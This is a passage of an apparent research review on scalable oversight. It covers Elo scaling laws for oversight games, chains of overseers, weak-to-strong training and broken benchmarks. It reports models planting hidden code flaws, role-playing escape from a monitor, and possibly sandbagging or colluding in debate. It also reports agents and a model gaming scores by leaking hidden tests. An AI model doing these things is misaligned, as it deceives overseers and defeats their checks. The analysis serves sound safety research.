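Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the test with the reward model trained on story verdicts, which produced the largest increase in evaluator error. They expect it to have the same problem, and they are very likely right, because that reward model was trained without seeing any stories. The programming result has held up best, although they only inspected the code for that experiment. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the students could run every program. But the reward was a rule that Wen and colleagues designed to copy the students' weaknesses, so this result also shows what can happen when a reward has a particular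 blind spot. A reward model trained on thousands of real verdicts about programs might have different blind spots.

### An experiment that could settle it

The quickest test would use the models Chandna and colleagues have already trained. People would judge answers from before and after training, on questions the model got wrong both times. If they approved many more of the later wrong answers, training would have made the model both more accurate and better at misleading people, and the original warning would apply even to a model with the full text. If they didn't, the original result depended on something in its set-up, though that could be the older model or the missing quotation check.

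It would take a larger experiment to find out which. Researchers would train the same starting model in four ways, varying whether it sees the full or the shortened story and whether the reward model sees the story. They would keep the instructions the same and leave out the quotation check. They would also repeat each training run, because two runs can end differently. If false approvals rose in all four versions, missing information wouldn't be the cause. If they rose only where the reward model couldn't see the story, developers could prevent much of the problem by giving it the material it needs. A fifth version, trained only to write more coherent arguments, would show how much of the increase comes from better writing.

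The human evaluation needn't take much longer than the 150 hours it took in the original study. To detect a 10-point difference between the increases in false approvals in two of the versions, researchers would need about 800 verdicts on wrong answers from before training and 800 from after it in each version, or 3,200 in total. At three minutes each, that is 160 hours. A model that is right 72% of the time leaves fewer shared errors to judge, so researchers would need more questions or several verdicts on each error.

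Nobody appears to have published such a test by October 2026. The closest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language. However, counting vague or unsupported claims doesn't show whether people approve more wrong answers. A new study should also vary the evaluators. Wen and colleagues tested only experienced readers and programmers with fixed time limits, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their results can't show whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

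## Fitting oversight success to the capability gap

To learn how oversight changes as the capability gap widens, researchers have to vary the ability of both the evaluator and the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by turning oversight into a two-player game. An overseer, called the Guard, tries to catch or stop a system, called Houdini, that is trying to get past it. Language models play both sides, and each game has one winner.

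The reason for quantifying oversight success is that safety rules in other risky fields use numbers. US rules, for example, require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours. Claims that weak overseers can supervise strong AI systems, however, have mostly been qualitative.

### From wins to scores

Each model plays each role against all the models, and the share of games the overseer wins goes into a table with one cell per pair. From this table, Engels and colleagues calculate two Elo scores for every model, one as overseer and one as the system. The scores are chosen so that this formula, which comes from chess, matches the results as closely as possible:

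overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 76% when the overseer leads by 200 points, and 91% when it leads by 400.

The next step is to relate these game scores to general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on ChatbotArena. They expected the relation to have three stages. Below some level of general ability, *g*₁, a model can't really play, as a toddler can't play chess, and its game score stays at a floor. Above *g*₁ the score rises in a straight line. Beyond a second level, *g*₂, more ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. In the middle stage,

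game score = floor + slope × (general score − *g*₁),

and above *g*₂ the score stays at a ceiling.

Suppose an overseer and a system start with equal game scores, and the system then gains 400 general points while the overseer stays the same. If the system's slope is 0.5, its game score rises by 200 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slope is 1, the game score rises by 400 points and the overseer wins only 9% of games. If the slope is 0, the overseer still wins half of the games. The effect of a capability gap on oversight therefore depends on the task.

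Engels and colleagues first tried the curve on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play, and the programs played one another. A program that crashed or made an invalid move lost.

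The results followed the three stages. The weakest models did about equally badly, scores then rose with general ability, and they levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models were off the curve, which Engels and colleagues say may be because ChatbotArena partly measures what people like rather than how able a model is. The results show that such a curve can occur, but this game has a ceiling because its perfect strategy fits in one sentence, and nobody knows of a perfect strategy for spotting deception. A ceiling also needn't make the two sides equal, because in this game the first player always beats an equally perfect opponent.

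### Four oversight games

| Game | How the system wins | Overseer's slope | System's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | It stays hidden until it has eliminated enough players | Steeper | Rising |
| Debate | The judge picks the wrong answer | Rising | Flat |
| Hidden flaws in code | The overseer misses a working flaw | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Simulated escape | An AI referee decides that it escaped | Rising | Mostly flat |

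In this version of the party game Mafia, five villagers played the overseer's part against one secret Mafia member. The Mafia member eliminated a player each night, and each day the survivors discussed whom they suspected and voted someone out. Both sides' scores rose roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers' rose faster. Engels and colleagues conclude that general ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. But a stronger overseer meant five better players who could pool their suspicions against a single opponent. Engels and colleagues tested only this set-up, and acknowledge that a different number of Mafia players, or players of mixed ability, could change the slopes.

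In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the system. The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Judges' scores rose with their ability, while debaters' scores stayed flat. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on QuALITY's stories and on a set of logic problems, but both sides' scores were mostly flat on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They call the main result promising because an overseer might remain effective even against extremely persuasive systems.

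The set-up probably produced much of that flat line. The game treats the debaters on both sides as one system, so if both improve, their improvements can cancel out. Engels and colleagues say they expected the debaters' scores to stay constant for this kind of reason. The result is decent evidence that an opponent can offset a debater's skill, but it doesn't show that stronger models are no better at misleading a judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* measures the advantage that a judge gives to honest debaters. Plotting that advantage against the debaters' ability would show more than a single score for both sides.

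The judges' rising scores also have two possible explanations. More able judges may weigh arguments better, or they may know more of the answers. The second is a serious possibility on TruthfulQA, where the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. Researchers could separate the two by also having each judge answer the questions without the debate.

In the code game, the system had to add a hidden flaw to a working program from APPS. It won only if the altered program still passed its tests, gave a wrong output on an input the system had chosen, and the overseer missed the flaw. Overseers started with a clear advantage, and even the strongest systems won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But the systems' scores rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' scores hardly rose. Engels and colleagues call this concerning.

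They also found that the more able systems were better at producing flaws that worked and passed the tests, but that overseers were about as likely to miss a working flaw whichever model had written it. The slope can therefore be steep without any change in the false approval rate. Suppose overseers miss 40% of working flaws, whichever system wrote them. A system that produces a working flaw in 20% of its attempts wins 8% of games, and one that does so in 60% of attempts wins 24%, a gain of 224 Elo points.

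In the simulated escape, one model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another played the monitor trying to contain it. In each of five rounds, each model sent a list of five planned actions to a referee, which combined them into a story and told each side what it could see. At the end, the referee decided whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. Monitors' scores rose with general ability, while the escaping models' scores stayed mostly flat.

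The referee was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was also one of the players. It may have limited how much ability could help, since a clever plan succeeds in such a story only if the referee judges it to be clever. It also introduced the same invented scientist in 12% of games, usually as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. Engels and colleagues offer another explanation, that all the models used much the same mix of strategies. The researchers tried to make the escaping side's scores rise with ability by limiting the number of actions and telling the referee to be strict, but this made little difference.

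### Why the slope and the head start both matter

An overseer can keep up with a system because it started ahead or because it gains more from progress. Both appear in one equation, as long as neither side is at a floor or a ceiling:

overseer's lead = head start + overseer's slope × overseer's progress − system's slope × system's progress.

The head start is the overseer's lead when both players start with the same general score, and progress is the number of general points each has gained since then. The table uses invented numbers for three tasks. In every cell, the overseer is 200 general points weaker than the system, and both gain 400 points from one column to the next.

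| Task | At the start | 400 points later | 800 points later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start 200, overseer's slope 1, system's slope 0.5 | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Head start 200, overseer's slope 0.5, system's slope 1 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Head start 400, overseer's slope 0.5, system's slope 1 | 76% | 50% | 24% |

The overseer's chance of winning ranges from 9% to 95% even though the capability gap stays the same. Success can be predicted from the gap alone only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, a test that an overseer passes today may be misleading about the same gap between stronger models. The third task initially looks safer than the first. Doubling its head start improves every result but delays the decline by only 400 points.

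Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts ahead, gains a lot from added capability, and faces a system that gains little from it. The code game meets only the first condition. The overseer's head start came partly from APPS's thorough tests, which caught many altered programs before an overseer had to judge them. If the slopes continued, a future model would be better at planting flaws than at finding them. Better tests could delay this, but preventing it would require an overseer that gains more from added capability.

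A high win rate may not be enough. Engels and colleagues point out that even a failure rate below 1% could be disastrous if a model were editing code for an organisation responsible for national security. Under the Elo formula, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of games, and about 2,000 points to lose only one in 100,000. These figures hold only if the formula is accurate for very rare failures, and 50 games per pair are too few to test that.

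### How much the fitted slopes can tell us

The slopes come from 14 models, with ChatbotArena ratings from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. The largest gap is therefore 274 points, so even a prediction for a 400-point gap goes beyond the data. The system had a higher rating than the overseer in 91 of the possible pairings of the 14 models, but it led by 200 points or more in only eight. The debate and escape games each had 13 models, because one model was no longer available for the debates and another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play the escape game.

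Adding models would help more than adding games. In the escape game, each model played 650 games in each role, enough to measure its average win rate to within about four percentage points. But each line is fitted to only 13 data points, which makes a weak slope hard to tell from a flat one. With 14 models, a correlation between general ability and game score must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. This may explain why the paper describes the escaping side's scores as mostly constant, while the researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says that both sides improved but that the overseers' fit was "much cleaner". The difference matters because a more able system poses no greater threat if the line is flat, but eventually will if it rises even gently.

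To decide whether a game needed a straight line or one that levels off, Engels and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data).

The researchers selected the curve with the lower value, so an extra bend has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into 14 points, but it can't detect a ceiling beyond the strongest model, and a ceiling on either side would change any long-range prediction. The bootstrapped intervals, which come from repeating the calculation on resampled data, have the same limitation. They describe the uncertainty for the models tested between February and April 2025 and can't show whether later kinds of model follow the same line.

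General ability is also hard to measure. The scale for the capability gap comes from ChatbotArena ratings, which are based on human preferences and so contain human evaluation errors. If a model learned to please raters without becoming more able, its rating would rise and its game score would look low for that rating. Random errors in the ratings would make all the slopes look flatter than they are. If raters find it hard to tell strong models apart, a large difference in ability shows up as a small difference in rating, which makes the slopes look steeper at the top of the scale. Engels and colleagues call the ratings imperfect but reasonable. Repeating the fit with scores from tests that have answer keys would show how much the slopes depend on the choice of scale.

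The systems also had no real reason to win, and role-playing an escape is very different from attempting one. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive rather than training them to be, because they couldn't retrain the many models that companies keep private. They acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. A capable model that safety training has made reluctant to play the villain will get a low score, and if more capable models are also more reluctant, the system's slope will look too flat.

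*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) avoids the role-play problem by training eight models to cheat by exploiting loopholes in mathematics tasks. The researchers then had monitors of three sizes read the models' written reasoning and flag the cheating. Larger monitors did better in every case, but one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion, so the gains from size may be levelling off. Stronger models' cheating was harder to catch, which the researchers attribute to the better quality of their written reasoning. The study doesn't fit Elo scores, and three monitors are too few to establish a ceiling, but it suggests that flat slopes for the system may not hold once models are trained to cheat.

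An overseer's slope can also depend on its instructions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where a perfect monitor would have been right every time. They averaged 60.9%, and each model's shortfall from a perfect score had no detectable link to its general ability (a correlation of 0.15). Yet a 20-line program could do the task perfectly, and telling the models what to compare cut the average shortfall from 39.1 points to 16.2. With nine models, the study could have detected only a strong link. Still, it shows that a group of overseers can do badly for a reason that a better prompt would largely fix. In that case, a nearly flat line like the one in the code game would reflect the prompt more than what able overseers can do.

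### Problems that better measurements wouldn't fix

More models, better ability ratings and trained adversaries would all improve the slopes. Other objections would remain even if researchers knew every slope exactly.

Scoring only wins and losses can leave out false alarms. In the code game, an overseer that flagged every program would never lose, so the game would also need sound programs and a penalty for flagging them. The games also measure different things, so a slope of 0.5 in one is not equivalent to a slope of 0.5 in another. For example, a debate judge who tosses a coin between two answers wins half the time, while a monitor that does nothing in the escape game could lose every time.

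Elo scores also assume that each model has one level of skill as an overseer, whatever system it faces. This assumption fails if a judge is especially likely to miss mistakes it would make itself. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that frontier models share many errors, so an overseer might do worse against a closely related model than against an unrelated one with the same score. Engels and colleagues report the win rate for every pair, so researchers could check this by looking for pairs that the formula predicts badly.

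A more serious problem is that a system may behave differently in a test than it does later. If it could recognise a test and chose to lose, its measured slope would be too low, and more games of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Engels and colleagues raise a related concern that in debate, two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Either behaviour could appear suddenly once models were capable enough, and a straight line fitted to results from weaker models would not predict it.

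The framework also treats an overseer's task as a single contest with a clear end. Engels and colleagues extend it to chains in which one overseer's success allows the next, but they tested only single steps. They consider more realistic settings, such as RLHF, the most important next step. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) study scaling in preference training, with lie detectors as part of the oversight, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

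No person played the overseer in any of the four games, so the fits don't show how quickly AI capability would outrun human evaluation. Researchers could add people without giving them a ChatbotArena rating by having them judge the same debates and programs, then calculating their overseer scores from how often they won. People might start well ahead in the code game, since Engels and colleagues say that many of the hidden flaws would be obvious to them.

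But people don't improve with each new generation of models, so an unaided person's slope is effectively zero, and only their head start and the system's slope would matter. In Mafia, the villagers' faster progress wouldn't help a human villager, who would fall further behind as the Mafia player improved. If a person started 400 points ahead of a system whose slope was 0.5, their chance of winning would fall from 91% to 50% once the system had gained 800 general points.

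## Chains of overseers and weak supervisors

People might oversee a system far more capable than themselves through a chain of models, where each model that passes its check becomes the overseer of a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how often it would succeed. Another approach trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's partly wrong labels, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant rather than its mistakes.

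### When extra steps help

A chain works only if every step works, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances:

chance that the chain succeeds = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Each *p* is one overseer's chance of winning its game, which comes from the Elo formula. The steps are equal in general ability. If the slopes for overseer and system are both 1, every step has the same odds, and the formula becomes

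chance = [1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*) / 400)]^(−*n*).

Here *n* is the number of steps, *G* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and *D* is the final system's lead in game score over the first overseer. The table uses *G* = 400.

| Steps | Equal game scores: each step | Equal game scores: whole chain | System 400 game points ahead: each step | System 400 game points ahead: whole chain |
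|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |

When the first overseer and the final system have equal game scores, the overseer would beat a system of its own general ability 91% of the time, because that system would be 400 general points weaker than the final one and so score 400 game points lower. With a model halfway between them, both overseers have part of this advantage. Each leads the system it oversees by 200 game points and wins 76% of its games, so the chance that both succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. A third step raises the chance of success at each step only to 82%, so the overall chance falls because one more step can fail.

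If the final system starts 400 game points ahead, the first overseer has no advantage even over a system of its own general ability. Each overseer is more likely to lose than to win, however short the steps, so extra steps only add chances to fail. At this gap in general ability, a second step helps only if the final system starts less than about 226 game points ahead.

For games that overseers nearly always win, Engels and colleagues derive that the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10) / 400, or about one step for every 174 general points. They also find that a wider general gap makes oversight easier if the difference in game scores stays fixed. With equal game scores and a general gap of 800, five steps would succeed 88% of the time, because systems near the first overseer's level would be very weak at the game. In practice, a more able system is usually better at the game too,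 so the difference in game scores wouldn't stay fixed.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes fitted to their four games to estimate how often the best chain would succeed at a general gap of 400. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. Debate has the highest rate partly because guessing wins half of all single debates.

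The 10.0% for code depends heavily on extending the fitted lines, because even the weakest overseers won nearly half their games against the strongest systems tested.

### Independence and trust

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could make errors add up or cancel out. If two overseers each succeed 76% of the time, the chain works 58% of the time when their failures are independent, 76% when they always fail together, and 52% when they never fail together.

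Shared blind spots lower the chain's result only if they lower individual overseers' success rates, which might happen when an overseer and the system it oversees are closely related. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (a 2026 survey) warns that reviews which depend on one another can undermine oversight, and that failures can persist from one model to its successors. Separate games can't reveal this, so testing for it would require running whole chains.

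The assumption that a checked model can be trusted is weaker still. An overseer wins the code game by catching a model that planted a flaw, and nobody would make that model the next overseer. Developers would first have to retrain it until it stopped planting flaws, and none of the four games tests whether they could. Retraining it on the overseer's verdicts might teach it to plant flaws that the overseer misses. A two-step chain requires one more successful retraining than direct oversight. If retraining works 85% of the time, the second step loses its advantage, because 0.58 × 0.85 is 0.49.

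*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a theoretical argument against such chains. A safety certificate covers a system at one moment. Whenever the system changes, someone has to work out the certificate again, and the changed system may already be acting in the meantime. The paper concludes that certifying each stage never certifies that safety will last. This rules out a general guarantee, but developers can still gather good evidence about a particular chain.

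Even a reliable chain becomes risky if developers use it often enough. Engels and colleagues consider the case where one failure means a permanent loss of control. A chain that succeeds 99% of the time would have about an even chance of completing 69 uses without a failure.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models, trained on correct answers, to supervise larger ones. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

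The experiments used 22 sets of language questions converted to yes-or-no form, chess puzzles that required finding the best move, and the private data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the share of the gap they recovered varied greatly.

| Task | Share of gap recovered by plain training | As the student grew larger | What helped |
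|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% at wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Fell | Intermediate models |
| Predicting human preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low | Extra training on the conversations, without the preference labels |

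Predicting preferences is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to models far more capable than people without better methods.

The share of the gap recovered can rise even as students fall further short of their potential. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, and a student that could reach 80% scores 70%. It has recovered half of the gap and falls 10 points short. If a larger student could reach 95% and scores 81%, it has recovered 60% of the gap but falls 14 points short. A student can also beat its supervisor, and so get a positive score, even if training on the supervisor's labels made it worse. In chess, some strong students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than the same model did without that training.

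Burns and colleagues tried a chain on chess puzzles, with two models between the supervisor and the largest student. Each model learned from the one before it and labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next. This clearly improved the results, especially for larger students. In early tests, the method helped only a little on language questions and not at all on preferences. These results fit the pattern for chains of overseers, where extra steps are worthwhile only if short steps are much more reliable than long ones. Short steps were much more reliable in chess, but on the other two tasks a wider gap between supervisor and student hadn't reduced the share recovered.

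### Why students can beat their supervisors

A strong model may already be able to do the task, so the supervisor's labels only have to show it which task is intended. It then has to avoid learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of these mistakes, although training rewarded copying. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises theoretical work with a similar explanation, that students gain when they cannot fit the supervisor's errors.

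The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor with many errors that the student filters out could therefore be more useful than one with fewer errors that the student learns.

More labels from a weak supervisor can also make the student less accurate. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, mistakes included. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 points on preferences and 15 on language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck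 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later large experiments in which adding labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its supervisor.

The method that worked best on language questions rewarded students for standing by their own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own firm answer.

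The student's firm answer is its prediction rounded to yes or no, and α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. This makes it easier for a student to overrule its supervisor, but it also strengthens the student's confident mistakes. It helps when the student is usually right in a disagreement, but a developer without ground truth can't check whether the student is usually right.

Two features of the experiment probably make the results too optimistic. The students hadn't learned to imitate small models, whereas future systems trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. The students had also probably seen similar questions answered by people before the experiment began, and nobody can supply such examples for abilities that no person has.

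### Later attempts to close the gap

Later work disagrees on how much the gap between supervisor and student matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two are closer in size. But its main example compares 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter supervisors teaching a 7-billion-parameter student, so the better result may come from a better supervisor rather than a smaller gap. The paper also reports that larger students made better use of weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the premise that directly imitating a weaker model limits a strong student, so it trains the student on the difference between two weak models, one better at the task than the other.

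The highest published share of the gap recovered comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a half-billion-parameter model's labels. The trained model had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

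The 97% is probably higher than the method would achieve on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test. Some also gamed the score. They learned the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up, and on programming tasks they ran the code instead of learning from the weak model. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries.

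Tests on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it recovered about twice as much as the human method. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, one of the agents' methods gained half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes it as one that had recovered 78%, so Anthropic may not have tested the best method at that scale.

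The search also relied on a score calculated from correct answers. The agents would have no such score for work that nobody can judge reliably, and a score based on the weak supervisor's own judgments would reward them for fooling the supervisor.

### Supervising only the easy problems

Supervisors could instead label only the problems they can judge reliably and hope that the training carries over to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on competition mathematics problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Using solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, they trained one model to write solutions and another to score them step by step. The scoring model then judged solutions to problems at every level.

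A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test when the scoring model weighted a vote among 1,024 attempts at each problem. An unweighted vote among 256 attempts reached 46.0% at best. The scoring model helped more on the harder problems, which led Sun and colleagues to conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. In programming, a scoring model trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7% when it chose among 16 attempts.

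The reinforcement learning results are less impressive than the overall gain, because most of the improvement came on easy problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the scoring model as its reward improved from 28.8% to 34.0% overall, and beat an earlier model trained on all five levels. But its accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. It solved about 23 more easy problems and 3 more hard ones.

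Newer studies mostly find that training on easy problems helps with problems of similar difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training transferred best between neighbouring difficulty levels, and hardly at all on one set of science questions. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods improved results on harder problems, but accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on harder problems did best on a test covering all levels, so lacking reliable labels for hard problems hurts performance.

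*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Training on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised an agent's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points. But the easy and hard tasks shared the same shop, so much of the gain may come from learning to use it.

Sun and colleagues judged their scoring models mainly by how well they picked a solution from many attempts. A model can do this well and still be unable to determine whether the chosen solution is right, since it has to pick one even when all the attempts are wrong. The results therefore don't show how often the models approve wrong solutions to hard problems.

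### Whether the supervisor can find the student's errors

The share of the gap recovered measures how good the student has become. It doesn't show whether the supervisor could catch the student's remaining errors, because the supervisor never judges the student's answers. Suppose the supervisor and the student both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
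| Supervisor right | 650 | 50 |
| Supervisor wrong | 200 | 100 |

The supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student 85%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor checks 1,000 of the student's answers by comparing them with its own. It approves 100 of the 150 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 67%, and rejects 200 of the 850 right ones. Its verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same rate as its own answers.

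Critique or debate might improve those verdicts, but training the student doesn't. Burns and colleagues hope that strong students could themselves become reward models for systems that people can't judge. They didn't test whether such a reward model would stay accurate when another model trained against it. Its errors would also be ones the original supervisor had failed to correct. Without ground truth, a developer would see only that the student and supervisor disagree on 250 questions, and couldn't tell the student's 200 corrections from its 50 new mistakes.

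## Evaluation when experts lack the answer or the time

Every measure of the evaluation gap needs a ground truth, which in the experiments described so far came from experts, test suites and answer keys. Ground truth may be missing because experts can't tell whether an output is right, or need months to find out. It may also be missing because there are too many outputs to judge carefully, even though experts could judge any one of them. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many outputs, but not when the output is a proof that none of the reviewers can follow.

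### Answer keys with mistakes in them

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a test of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. A model submits its answer as a short program, so nobody has to judge its reasoning, but the score's accuracy depends on the answer key being correct.

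Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and reviewed one another's work. Epoch AI also had experts review a random sample a second time, and they found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. It fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. So 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, had errors.

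If the earlier sample resembled the whole set, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the errors. They may have used a narrower definition of an error, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evaluation failed, and Epoch AI then repaired it by having AI look for errors and people check what it found. The repair may be incomplete, because this kind of review can miss mistakes that the AI models also make.

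Errors in an answer key distort evaluation more as models improve. Suppose a third of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that solves 10% of the problems will have about 93% of its answers marked wrong, and nearly all of those will be wrong. A model that solves 90% will have 40% marked wrong, but three quarters of those will be correct answers to problems the key gets wrong.

OpenAI had a similar experience with programming tests. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that widely used test with SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro gives a model a real software project, asks for a new feature, and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

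OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, and two groups reviewed the flagged tasks. One group, made up of AI agents that could run the code and a researcher who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27% of the whole test). The other, made up of experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI settled on about 30%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

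Some tasks were unfair to models because the tests demanded details missing from the instructions. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, more than any other fault, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents were worst at spotting the fault that makes a model look better than it is. Models must also have passed some broken tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80% of all tasks, then at least 8% to 14% of all tasks were both broken and passed.

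OpenAI didn't repair this test. It retracted its recommendation and asked for new tests written by experienced developers.

### A score that depends on how to treat cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed part of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

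| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimate moves so much partly because long tasks are scarce. In the version of the suite METR introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

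METR knew what the model had done in these cases, but not whether it could have completed the same tasks without cheating. Counting every detected cheat as a failure assumes that it never could, which probably makes the estimate too low. Undetected cheating would raise the estimate, because METR would have counted it as success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so this evaluation didn't produce the number it was meant to. METR still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is weaker evidence, particularly about a model that might depart from the trend.

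### Proofs that few people can follow

Experts can still judge research mathematics if someone pays for their time. First Proof, a project run by leading mathematicians, gave four AI systems ten research problems and hired specialists to grade the answers. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that normally takes half a year or more for a single proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The graders accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to patch. The best system got "six or seven" right, with the exact count uncertain because some of its answers were borderline.

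On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If First Proof's four systems each answered all ten problems, its graders judged 40 proofs in two days. At that pace, the same graders would need 36 days of full-time work to judge OpenAI's manuscripts, which also cover many more fields.

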